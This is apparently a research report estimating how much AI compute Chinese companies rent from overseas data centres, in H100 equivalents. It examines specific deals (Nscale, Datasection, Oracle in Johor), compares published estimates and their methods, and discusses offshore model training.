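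Datasection is buying more chips but has not tied them to a particular customer. In May 2026 it agreed to pay about $325 million for 5,080 B300s (Datasection, 2026), which w.media places at Inzai, near Tokyo. It also plans to expand its Sydney site to 30,000 chips eventually. Crediting all of these chips to Tencent would be a guess. The Inzai order cost about $64,000 per chip, compared with $52,000 for the Sydney order five months earlier, so conversions from dollars to chips go out of date quickly.

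### How a share listing exposed ByteDance's rental in Norway

ByteDance rents 2,304 B200s from the British company Nscale at a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. That is about 5,800 H100e, almost exactly the size of INF Tech's rental in Indonesia.

The rental became public because Nscale wants to sell shares in New York. In its September 2026 prospectus, Nscale warned investors that it depended on a few customers but did not name the largest. US securities rules also required it to attach its important contracts as exhibits, including a $105 million loan agreement for which Macquarie Bank acts as agent. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, explains that the agreement identifies the 2,304 chips the loan pays for and a cloud services contract with Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.

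A loan agreement is a plausible place for the tenant's name to appear. A neocloud often borrows to buy its chips and repays the loan from the rent, so the lender needs to know who the tenant is.

Neither document mentions ByteDance. The Financial Times reported that Spring is ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and supplied nearly three-quarters of Nscale's revenue in 2025. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) gives the share as 73%, or about $24 million of $33 million. A legal document supports the chip count and the contract, but the evidence for ByteDance's part in the deal is the newspaper's report. That evidence is still better than the evidence for Tencent in Osaka, because a subsidiary's ownership is fairly easy to check.

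The revenue also fits the chip count. At the Osaka price, 2,304 chips would cost about $62 million a year to rent, so $24 million in revenue is between four and five months' rent. The parties signed the loan agreement in June 2025 and revised it in September, so the chips could plausibly have started work in the second half of the year.

Macquarie also required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report any suspicious configurations, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. This condition is unusual among the publicly known terms of these deals. The bank presumably wanted it because a breach of export rules could have stopped the rent payments and left the loan unpaid. Nobody has published what Nscale found.

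The Financial Times identified the suppliers of the Glomfjord servers as Aivres and Kaytus, which belong to the Chinese technology group Inspur. The US government has put Inspur on its Entity List, but not these two subsidiaries. Aivres is also the supplier in ByteDance's deal with Aolani Cloud in Malaysia. Nscale owns the Glomfjord chips once it has bought them, regardless of who supplied them.

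### ByteDance's larger deal with Nscale

ByteDance probably rents more from Nscale than the 2,304 chips in the loan agreement. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Nscale would need a US licence to keep serving ByteDance from both Iceland and Norway. Nobody has published a chip count for Iceland, but there are two rough ways to estimate the combined total.

The first estimate uses Nscale's borrowing. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, puts Macquarie's loans connected with the ByteDance business at $332 million. The Glomfjord loan came to about $45,600 per chip. If the rest of the money was lent at a similar amount per chip, $332 million would cover about 7,300 chips, or 18,000 H100e.

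The second estimate uses Nscale's revenue. Its largest customer accounted for 52% of its $140.6 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. At the Osaka price, that would rent about 5,400 chips for six months, or 13,500 H100e. Nscale does not name this customer either, but it is probably still ByteDance. According to Faisal, Nscale expects the customer's share to fall below 20% as its contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic grow, so the customer is very unlikely to be either of them.

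The two estimates are reasonably close, given how few inputs they use. The revenue estimate could be too high if ByteDance pays more per hour than Datasection's customer, and the loan estimate could be too high if some of the loans paid for buildings and networking. The revenue method is better for estimating how many chips were running, because Nscale could borrow for chips it had not yet installed.

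### Nscale's $3 billion of Chinese contracts

The Financial Times' unnamed sources put all of Nscale's Chinese contracts at $3 billion, but that total covers deals at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). ByteDance's leases are for compute in Norway and Iceland, and Tencent's is for the 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. Nscale also discussed a lease with Alibaba, but it does not appear to be final and should not be counted.

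The total is much larger than expected from the known chip counts. At the Osaka price of about $27,000 per chip per year, $3 billion would rent 37,000 chips for three years or 22,000 for five, which is between 55,000 and 92,000 H100e. Tencent's Indonesian chips would make up about 15,000 of this, and the estimates for ByteDance in Norway and Iceland another 13,500 to 18,000. That would leave roughly 20,000 to 60,000 H100e for ByteDance's later expansion or for unnamed customers.

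That remainder is weak evidence because nobody has published the contracts' length, and the $3 billion could include power, storage or options to extend. It is also unclear how much of it will survive the November rule. CFi.CN reports that Macquarie can demand early repayment if the rule forces Nscale to end its work for ByteDance. Nscale, which has put off its share listing, says it is confident of finding other customers if it has to. If it finds them, the chips will keep running but will no longer count as Chinese use.

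### The Gulf

No public source documents how many AI chips Chinese companies rent in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. Press reports in January 2026 said Chinese companies were negotiating for capacity in the region, but no signed contract that names the tenant, the operator and the number of chips has become public since. The reported talks show that there was demand and are leads for further research, but they can't be counted toward a total of rented chips.

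Datasection has the most specific plan that might involve a Chinese tenant. In February 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with National Pulse Group, a Dubai company, for a data centre of about 150 to 180 megawatts, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Signing of Memorandum of Understanding for AI Infrastructure Development* (2026). Datasection's list of possible projects includes 70,000 B300s in the UAE. The two figures are consistent, since at Sydney's rate of 20 megawatts per 10,000 chips, 70,000 would need 140 megawatts.

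Those chips would amount to 175,000 H100e, several times what Datasection is known to rent to its unnamed customer. But Datasection leaves the project out of its revenue forecast, and the partners also talk about AI platforms for governments and businesses. The only link to China is that Datasection's biggest existing customer is reportedly Tencent. That is too little evidence to include the project in a table of Chinese rentals, even as a planned figure.

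Gulf operators have also had to distance themselves from China to get American chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

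G42's promise was about its suppliers, so it could stop buying from Huawei and still rent chips to Alibaba. The reporting requirements are a stronger check, because an operator that has to account for its chips to the US government would find it hard to hide a tenant as large as ByteDance is in Johor. Smaller rentals, or rentals from operators outside these agreements, would be easier to miss. Chinese use is therefore probably lower in the Gulf than in Malaysia, but nobody has the data to show that it is zero.

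### ByteDance in Brazil

ByteDance's large data center project in Brazil is still under construction and may not involve rented AI chips. It is at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, and has a planned capacity of 300 megawatts. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that ByteDance is considering a larger second phase and is looking for developers to build it.

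ByteDance's search for developers suggests that it would rather lease the buildings than construct them. It does not show who would own the machines inside, which determines whether they count as rented.

As in Thailand, the US licence requirement means any advanced AI chips at Pecém would probably belong to someone other than ByteDance. But much of the site could hold ordinary servers that store and deliver TikTok videos. The port project can get tax incentives by serving customers abroad, which it could do with video delivery as well as AI. ByteDance has also held early talks about a separate site for Brazilian customers.

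300 megawatts could power about 210,000 H100s. That would be one of the largest entries in any list of Chinese offshore compute, so a power figure alone is not enough evidence to include it. Brazil is also one of the five countries that have needed a licence for advanced chips since November 2026, which makes it even less likely that the halls will fill with restricted hardware soon.

### Data centres inside the United States

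Chinese companies have also rented chips in the United States. ByteDance reportedly rented them from Oracle there before the two companies expanded in Johor. Tan thinks such rentals probably continue but found much less information about them than about those in Southeast Asia. Nobody has published a chip count, a contract value or a current list of tenants.

Export controls were a poor source of information, because a chip that an American cloud company buys for an American data centre never leaves the country. Tan adds that selling chips inside the United States does not count as an export, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. A Chinese company's American subsidiary could therefore have bought chips outright, so finding a Chinese company's workloads in a Virginia data centre would not prove that it was renting.

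Tan's explanation for the apparent preference for other countries is that the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets it collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. This is plausible but fits ByteDance less well, because its main partner in Johor is an American cloud company. Land and electricity may have mattered as much as privacy in Johor.

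The lack of data matters because the American stock is so large. At 72% of the world's 20 million H100e, it would be roughly 14 million. If Chinese companies rented 1% of it, they would have about 140,000 H100e, more than all the documented deals in Japan, Australia, Norway and Iceland combined. No evidence supports the 1% figure in particular, and the true share could be close to zero.

### The deals in H100e

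The Osaka and Glomfjord clusters total about 18,000 H100e, around 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for the Nusajaya campus in Johor. They are the only two with both a published chip count and good reason to think they have been running. The table leaves out Tencent's Indonesian chips, which are in the Southeast Asian table, and both tables use "running" in the same sense.

| Tenant, operator and place | Reported value | Running (H100e) | Planned or not known to be running (H100e) | Main evidence |
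|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (unconfirmed), Datasection, Osaka | $406 million over three years | 12,500 | None reported | Company announcements for the chips; unnamed sources for the tenant |
| Tencent (unconfirmed), Datasection, Sydney | $800 million over three years | None confirmed | 25,000 | Company announcements for the chips; unnamed sources for the tenant |
| ByteDance, Nscale, Glomfjord | About $24 million of revenue in 2025 | 5,800 | None reported | Loan agreement; Financial Times for the link to ByteDance |
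| ByteDance, Nscale, rest of Norway and Iceland | Part of Nscale's $3 billion | Unknown | Roughly 8,000 to 12,000 | Inference from loans and revenue |
| Rest of Nscale's Chinese contracts | Part of Nscale's $3 billion | Unknown | Perhaps 20,000 to 60,000 | Unnamed sources for the value; inference for the chips |
| Chinese tenants in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | No figure | No figure | No figure | Reports of negotiations |
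| ByteDance, Pecém, Brazil | No figure | None | Not counted, as the chips' type and owner are unknown | Unnamed sources |
| Chinese tenants in the United States | No figure | No figure | No figure | Unnamed sources and analysts' judgement |

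## From known deals to a total: the published estimates

Only three rentals have both a published chip count and good evidence that the chips are running: INF Tech's in Indonesia, ByteDance's in Glomfjord, and one in Osaka that newspapers attribute to Tencent. Together they come to about 24,000 H100e, while the lowest published total for all Chinese rentals is 670,000 H100e. Most of the difference depends on how much ByteDance rents in Johor, which nobody has published. At least one of the totals also includes an allowance for undiscovered deals.

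| Estimate | Date | Method | Offshore rented compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply side | Spring 2026 | Adds up ranges for known clusters and allows for unknown ones | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | Spring 2026 | Works back from AI workloads to chips | No separate figure; 2.8 million for all of China's compute |
| King | May 2026 | Reported deals as a floor, rentable chips as a ceiling | 670,000 to 9 million |
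| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | Adds up chips by source | About 1 million |

### ChinaTalk's count of chips

Aqib Zakaria's supply-side count for ChinaTalk has four parts.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
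| Offshore rentals | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The rental figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. Zakaria set a range of plausible sizes for each known cluster or group of data centres, and another range for a multiplier that accounts for undiscovered rentals. Each run draws a random value from every range, adds the sizes and applies the multiplier. In an invented example, a run might draw 400,000 H100e for Johor, 250,000 for everything else and a multiplier of 1.5, which gives 975,000. The median is the middle result of many thousands of runs.

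The simulation's accuracy is limited by the ranges it uses. The biggest variable is the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor. The ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres are based on tender documents and press reports. The multiplier has the least evidence behind it, since nobody can observe what share of deals has gone unreported.

The median estimate for 2025 in Zakaria's smuggling simulation rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors described the Supermicro scheme. A reliable figure for Johor could easily change the rental estimate by more than that.

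The published range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is cautious. It almost exactly matches the sum of the four low ends (1.75 million) and the sum of the four high ends (4.82 million), and the true total would only be that low or that high if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a 90% range would be very roughly 2.2 to 4 million. This narrowing doesn't apply to the rental estimate on its own, whose high end is three times its low end.

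ChinaTalk describes the rented part as compute that China "can remotely access", which doesn't distinguish running chips from chips on order. This distinction matters a lot in a year when ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani was 25 times as large as everything Aolani was running.

### King's floor and ceiling

King, writing in the newsletter The Substrate, set a lower and an upper bound instead of simulating a central estimate. The lower bound comes from the deals that journalists have reported. She calculated the upper bound from the number of chips that anyone could rent, using a series of subtractions.

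| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Subtract sales to China and to companies that don't sell cloud services | 16 million |
| Subtract compute set aside for US frontier labs | 11 million |
| Subtract other owners' chips that are not for rent | 9 million |

The third row removes about 5 million H100e, and later figures from Epoch AI support a number of that size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together used 4.5 million at the end of 2025, and King also subtracted data centres that opened as late as May 2026, to allow for the months it takes to test new chips. Meta and xAI don't belong in this step because they were not mainly cloud companies. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, also fits.

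The last row is harder to check because it depends on sorting the owners that Epoch AI groups under "Other". Epoch AI says this category includes dozens of neoclouds, as well as computing projects backed by governments outside the United States. Neoclouds rent out most of their chips, but the government-backed projects may not. Many Chinese tenants probably also rent from owners in this category, because it includes operators such as Nscale.

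The 9 million is best read as the compute left after excluding what is obviously unavailable to Chinese companies. Banks, universities, drug companies and thousands of start-ups rent from the same clouds, and the cloud companies need chips for their own products. For instance, Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 0.7 million H100e of Google's running chips served products other than DeepMind's models. The import data also put only about 3.6 million H100e outside the United States and China. Chinese companies could therefore rent 9 million only if more than 5 million were in American data centres, where nobody has documented a large cluster for a Chinese tenant.

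King doesn't believe the ceiling either. She calls it outsized compared with what reporters have found, and thinks the actual number is probably around 670,000 if the reports are accurate. The number of rented chips actually running could be lower, because reported deals include capacity that is still on order and some reports may be wrong about the tenant. Known deals outside Johor total about 400,000 chips on the most generous reading, and several of those became public only after May, so it would be hard to reach 670,000 without a large figure for Johor.

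### ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads

Nick Corvino's companion estimate for ChinaTalk starts from the work that China's AI systems do. He estimates that running finished models for users, known as inference, keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are never fully busy, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. Corvino assumes 55% use, so the work needs

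237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.

For training, he begins with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese lab DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, and raises this by half because he thinks Chinese labs understate their compute. He then builds up a national total from five large labs, ten medium-sized ones, five state or military-linked developers and several other kinds of model. The result is about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% use, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, and the country needs

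298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e.

Inference and training together need about 558,000. Corvino calls this the minimum installed base. He then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment, and divides:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

Zakaria and Corvino did not share their numbers until both had finished, so nobody adjusted one estimate to fit the other. The match is still weak evidence for Zakaria's estimate of a million rented chips, because China could run all the workloads in Corvino's estimate without renting anything. Zakaria counts about 1.8 million H100e inside China, more than three times the 558,000 that those workloads require.

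The agreement comes from the 20% assumption. With 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million. If Chinese companies rented no chips, the 558,000 would be 31% of the chips in China, one percentage point above the highest share Corvino considers plausible.

The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for most of the year. At an average moment, 237,000 inference chips and about 34,000 training chips are working. If those 271,000 are 20% of the fleet, the fleet is about 1.4 million, which is less than ChinaTalk's count for China alone. Using 10% instead would bring the fleet back to 2.7 million, so the method can't settle the question either way.

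Some of the inputs are also uncertain, as Corvino admits. The largest inference category is business customers, at 50,000 H100e. He calculates the American figure partly from OpenAI's disclosure of how many organisations use more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a year, assuming that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour. He then assumes that Chinese demand is 40% of the American total. He estimates that 300 million casual users need only about 1,000 H100e, but at 1,000 tokens each per day and the same processing rate, they would need nearly 16,000. He may be assuming much smaller models for casual questions, but the difference changes the final total by about 130,000 H100e.

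Rented chips are especially hard to reconcile with a fleet that is 80% idle. Corvino attributes the low utilization partly to chips in transit and new clusters that are still starting up, but a tenant usually starts paying when the machines work, and then pays by the hour whether it uses them or not. If Chinese companies kept a million rented H100e 55% busy, those chips alone would do twice as much work as Corvino finds in the whole country. The rental estimate may be too high. Corvino's list of workloads may also leave out much of what Chinese companies do for customers abroad. The recommendation systems he lists, for example, are those of domestic apps such as Douyin and Taobao.

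### Adding up the known deals

A simple sum shows which assumptions matter. The three columns below are illustrations, with every Blackwell chip at 2.5 H100s.

| Deals | Low (H100e) | Middle (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Osaka and Glomfjord | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Aolani, Sydney, Tencent in Indonesia, ByteDance's other chips from Nscale | 0 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Alibaba through Megaspeed | 0 | 86,000 | 190,000 |
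| ByteDance through Oracle at Nusajaya | 160,000 | 292,000 | 584,000 |
| Total | 184,000 | 542,000 | 938,000 |

The low column counts only chips known to be running. It assumes that ByteDance rents half of the Nusajaya campus in Johor and that all the chips there are as old as those in the first two buildings. The middle column uses Epoch AI's chip count for the campus and again assigns half to ByteDance. The high column assigns the whole campus to ByteDance and assumes that every chip Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites serves Alibaba or another Chinese tenant. The middle and high columns mix running chips with planned ones, as some published estimates probably do.

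Nusajaya makes up 87% of the low total, 54% of the middle one and 62% of the high one. The uncertainty about this site is much larger than the uncertainty about any other. The difference between ByteDance using none of the campus and all of it is about as large as a hundred more deals the size of INF Tech's.

Any of the three columns' totals can be scaled up to match ChinaTalk's median of 1,026,000. The low total needs a multiplier of 5.6, the middle one 1.9 and the high one 1.1. A multiplier of 1.1 would mean reporters have found nearly all of the rented compute, while 5.6 would mean they have missed more than four-fifths of it.

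The estimate also depends on which deals the multiplier applies to. Doubling the whole middle total gives 1,084,000, while doubling only the deals outside Nusajaya gives a total of 792,000. The second approach seems more sensible to the extent that large clusters are easier to find. A campus that uses as much power as a city is visible from space, so finding one gives little reason to expect that everyone has missed another. Small rentals in shared data centres are much easier to overlook.

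The choice of unit can change the total by as much as adding a large cluster would. One forecast put the ByteDance–Oracle cluster at 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is 575,000 to 625,000 H100e at 8 bits but 850,000 to 950,000 by total processing performance, the measure in the US rules. The difference of about 300,000 is more than all the other deals in the middle column. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that newer models increasingly use 4-bit numbers, which is a reason to use the higher figure. But the published totals count H100 equivalents at 8 bits, so an analyst who converts a cluster by total processing performance before adding it to those totals will overstate its size.

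Even the 8-bit figure is easy to get wrong. The same article gives the B200 about 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity. Zakaria's factor of 2.5 implies half that, which matches the usual specifications. Using the larger number would count each B200 as five H100s and double the estimated size of most of the known deals.

### Checking against rents, purchase prices and megawatts

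Contract values provide a partial check on the chip counts. Tencent's contracts with Datasection are worth $1.2 billion, Nscale's Chinese contracts are worth about $3 billion, and Alibaba's subsidiary paid $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia. At the Osaka rent of about $27,000 per chip per year, the total of $8.4 billion would pay for 104,000 Blackwells over three years or 62,000 over five, a range of 156,000 to 259,000 H100e. The chip counts for the same customers in the sum above come to between 154,000 and 258,000 H100e. The inputs are too rough to expect so close a match, since the contract lengths are mostly unknown and some of the chip counts were themselves worked out from rents. But the check suggests that the entries for Alibaba and Tencent are about the right size.

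Renting the 1,026,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate would cost about $11 billion a year at the Osaka price, but these contracts account for at most $2.8 billion of that. ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle would have to account for much of the difference. At the same price, all of Nusajaya would rent for $6.3 billion a year, nearly 40% of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025. That is a lot for one tenant at one campus, though ByteDance was reportedly prepared to spend $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026.

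These conversions are sensitive to the price. The Osaka deal works out at about $1.24 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI assumes $1.50 to $2.50 for the compute that Anthropic rented in 2024, with a median of $1.95. At that median, a million H100e would cost over $17 billion a year. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the same contract value buys more H100e in 2026 than in 2024. Very large tenants also get discounts, so a given sum would rent more chips.

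Purchase prices are no more reliable. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) gives a value of over $2.5 billion for the Aolani cluster, or about $69,000 per chip. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, at an average of $34,000 each. Dividing that spending by the Aolani price would give only about 66,000 chips. This would miss half the chips but less than half the computing power, because the cheaper chips were presumably older.

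Megawatts work better if one knows the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes 1,453 watts of computing equipment for each H100, including its share of the server and network, and 2,090 watts for each GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports

- 1,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, and
- 1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s.

The GB200 figure of 1,210 is slightly below the 1,300 that Epoch AI's data imply for Nusajaya's newer buildings. Using it for those buildings would lower the campus total from 584,000 H100e to around 546,000. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty over what share of the campus ByteDance rents from Oracle.

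The high column's 584,000 H100e were probably not all running in DayOne's Johor halls at the end of January 2026, even if every hall held Oracle's chips for ByteDance. DayOne reported 390 megawatts in service across Johor at that time, which could supply at most about 270,000 H100e with H100s or 470,000 with GB200s.

The computing equipment for a million rented H100e would need about 850 megawatts if all the chips were Blackwells, or nearly 1,500 if all were H100s. Chinese cloud companies lease about 2 gigawatts overseas, according to the SemiAnalysis figures, excluding chips they rent from Western clouds. That is enough power for a million H100e, but much of it may be running ordinary servers, so this comparison only shows that the estimate is physically possible.

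### Why rentals add 60% in one estimate and 80% in another

King writes that rentals could be increasing China's AI compute by over 60%, and that ChinaTalk's estimate would increase it by at least 80%. Part of the difference is that ChinaTalk's figure for rentals is larger. But if 670,000 H100e adds 60%, a million should add 90%. The first percentage implies that China has about 1.1 million H100e without rentals, and the second implies up to 1.25 million. King may just be using "at least" loosely.

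Both bases are close to Epoch AI's figures for legal imports plus Chinese-made chips, which work out to a little over 1 million from its ownership data and about 1.2 million from its smuggling report. ChinaTalk's own base is larger, mostly because it adds smuggled chips and chips from several small Chinese makers, so the same rentals are smaller relative to it.

| What China has before rentals | Size (H100e) | 670,000 rented adds | 1,026,000 rented adds |
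|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, Epoch AI | About 1.1 million | 61% | 93% |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk | 1.36 million | 49% | 75% |
| The same plus smuggled chips, ChinaTalk | 1.82 million | 37% | 56% |

A claim that rentals add 60% could therefore refer to the smaller estimate relative to the smallest base or, roughly, the larger estimate relative to the largest base. The last row best shows how much rentals expand the compute Chinese companies can use, because its base includes smuggled chips, which work as well as any others.

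A Chinese official figure might eventually help to establish the base. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that gives the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If these are 16-bit operations, as is usual in Chinese statistics, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. If they are 8-bit operations, it equals about 0.8 million H100s.

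### Chips counted as both rented and smuggled

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically reached China and explicitly excludes cloud compute that Chinese customers use abroad, so no chip can belong in both categories at the same time. Estimates of the two still overlap because analysts often don't know where a chip is.

Megaspeed is the clearest case of overlap between the estimates. A rental count that includes all 136,000 chips it imported overlaps with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which treats the 50,000 that Nvidia's inspections didn't find as possibly smuggled. The overlap could be as large as 111,000 H100e, about a tenth of ChinaTalk's central estimate for rentals. *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS investigation (Kondi 2026), also examines the importer's ownership as one of three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China.

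Subtracting 111,000 from the sum would not fully correct the error, because Epoch AI scales up the cases it knows about. Its diversion method works roughly like this:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged diversions × share that is true ÷ share that anyone detects.

At the central values of 80% and about 25% in Epoch AI's model, each alleged chip adds around 3.3 chips to the estimate. If the model counts half of Megaspeed's missing chips on average, they add 55,000 H100e to the allegations and roughly 180,000 H100e to the estimate based on them. If the chips turned up in a Malaysian warehouse, the smuggling figure would have to fall by more than the number of chips the analyst had double-counted. The final estimate blends this method with one based on sellers in China, which reduces the effect.

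Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which creates a similar problem for rental estimates based on Malaysia's imports. At the Aolani price, $3.2 billion would buy 46,000 B200s, or 115,000 H100e. Some of these servers may also be Megaspeed's, so it would be wrong to add this figure to the 111,000.

ChinaTalk's total is less likely to count the same chips twice, because its smuggling estimate builds on an older figure from the Center for a New American Security and on reported cases such as Supermicro. The risk is greater if someone replaces ChinaTalk's 452,000 smuggled H100e with Epoch AI's 660,000 and leaves the rental estimate unchanged. That would raise China's total to about 3.05 million H100e, and some of the increase might be chips that the rental estimate already covers. It is safer to list Megaspeed's missing chips separately until someone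 finds them.

### Estimates since June 2026

The Institute for Progress, the think tank whose chip production figures Feith cites, published a newer estimate in October 2026. According to ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site that summarises a South China Morning Post report, the institute thinks China has access to 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million through foreign clouds. It forecasts that the total will reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, and the rented part 2.8 million.

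The rental figure is the same as ChinaTalk's from the spring, but the total is 1.8 million H100e higher. If both estimates are right, China's domestic supply doubled in about half a year while rentals did not grow. Flat rentals are hard to reconcile with the construction in Johor, so differences in method probably explain much of the change. The new total is not far from the roughly 5 million H100e that China would need at the end of 2026 in the slowest of Corvino's three scenarios, in which inference doubles.

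The Institute for Progress's forecast for 2027 is already out of date. The institute made it before the US began to require licences for much of this business in November, and rented compute accounts for over 40% of the growth it expected. The forecast is best read as what might have happened without the licence requirement. The institute was also arguing for tighter limits on remote access at the time, though that doesn't make its estimate wrong.

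AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies tried to rent more capacity just before the rule because they feared Washington would tighten its restrictions. None of the estimates above would include any contracts they signed, though machines that had not yet arrived may now need a licence.

An official count may be on the way. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. Officials can ask operators for the tenant names and chip counts that Zakaria and King had to guess. A count of Oracle's chips in Johor would by itself narrow the range of estimates more than many small discoveries would.

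## Whether the rented machines train models or serve users

Chinese tenants can use rented chips for training or for inference (serving users), but only training gives them a new model to take home.

Whether rented machines train models or serve users affects how much offshore rentals add to China's AI development. A company may train in Johor only because it can't buy the same chips for Shanghai. But TikTok would need servers abroad even without US export controls, because its users are outside China, and so would Alibaba's cloud business to serve its foreign customers. Renting may still get these businesses better chips than they could buy.

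Nobody has published a breakdown of how Chinese tenants use the chips. Reporters have described one company's training trip in detail and have sources on several others. The evidence that tenants use the chips to serve users is mostly indirect.

### The hard drives flown to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of offshore training. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers fed the data into the servers and later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

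Before the trip, engineers in China had spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data was abroad. They flew the drives out because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. That is plausible for a slow connection. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take

80 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 megabits per second = 6.4 million seconds,

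or 74 days. The results are far easier to move. On the same connection, 500 gigabytes would take about 11 hours.

Some retellings give a much larger amount of data. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* puts it at 4.8 petabytes by counting 80 terabytes on each drive. No hard drive on sale at the time held that much. Spread over all 60 drives, 80 terabytes is about 1.3 terabytes each, an ordinary size.

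The company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began stricter audits of who was using the chips, and the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent, so anyone who saw only the new contract would have recorded the tenant as Malaysian.

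AI servers usually hold eight chips, so 300 of them would have about 2,400. That is enough to train a serious model. If the chips were similar to those DeepSeek used, training its V3 model on them would have taken 48 days. But it is unknown how good the Malaysian model was, and one company's trips are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek

Much larger companies also train in the region, according to a November 2025 Financial Times report, reprinted in the Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said Alibaba (maker of Qwen) and ByteDance (maker of Doubao) were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, typically under leases with non-Chinese operators.

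The same people said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20. The timing is slightly odd, because the H20 was better suited to serving users than to training. Perhaps companies that could no longer buy H20s switched their older Nvidia chips in China from training to serving users, and trained more models abroad.

The report does not identify which version of Qwen or Doubao was involved, a site, or the share of training that had moved offshore, but later evidence is consistent with it. ByteDance planned its cluster with Aolani in Malaysia for research and development. When Tencent warned investors in November 2026 that it would have less high-end computing power overseas, DIGITIMES' headline linked the US limits to model training.

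DeepSeek was an exception. The Financial Times' sources said it trained in China, where it had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans. Huawei had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help develop Chinese chips.

Later reports still place DeepSeek's training in China, but on newer hardware. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six people who said the company was using several thousand smuggled Blackwells. A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that the chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. A Chinese model trained on Blackwells was therefore not necessarily trained abroad.

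### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

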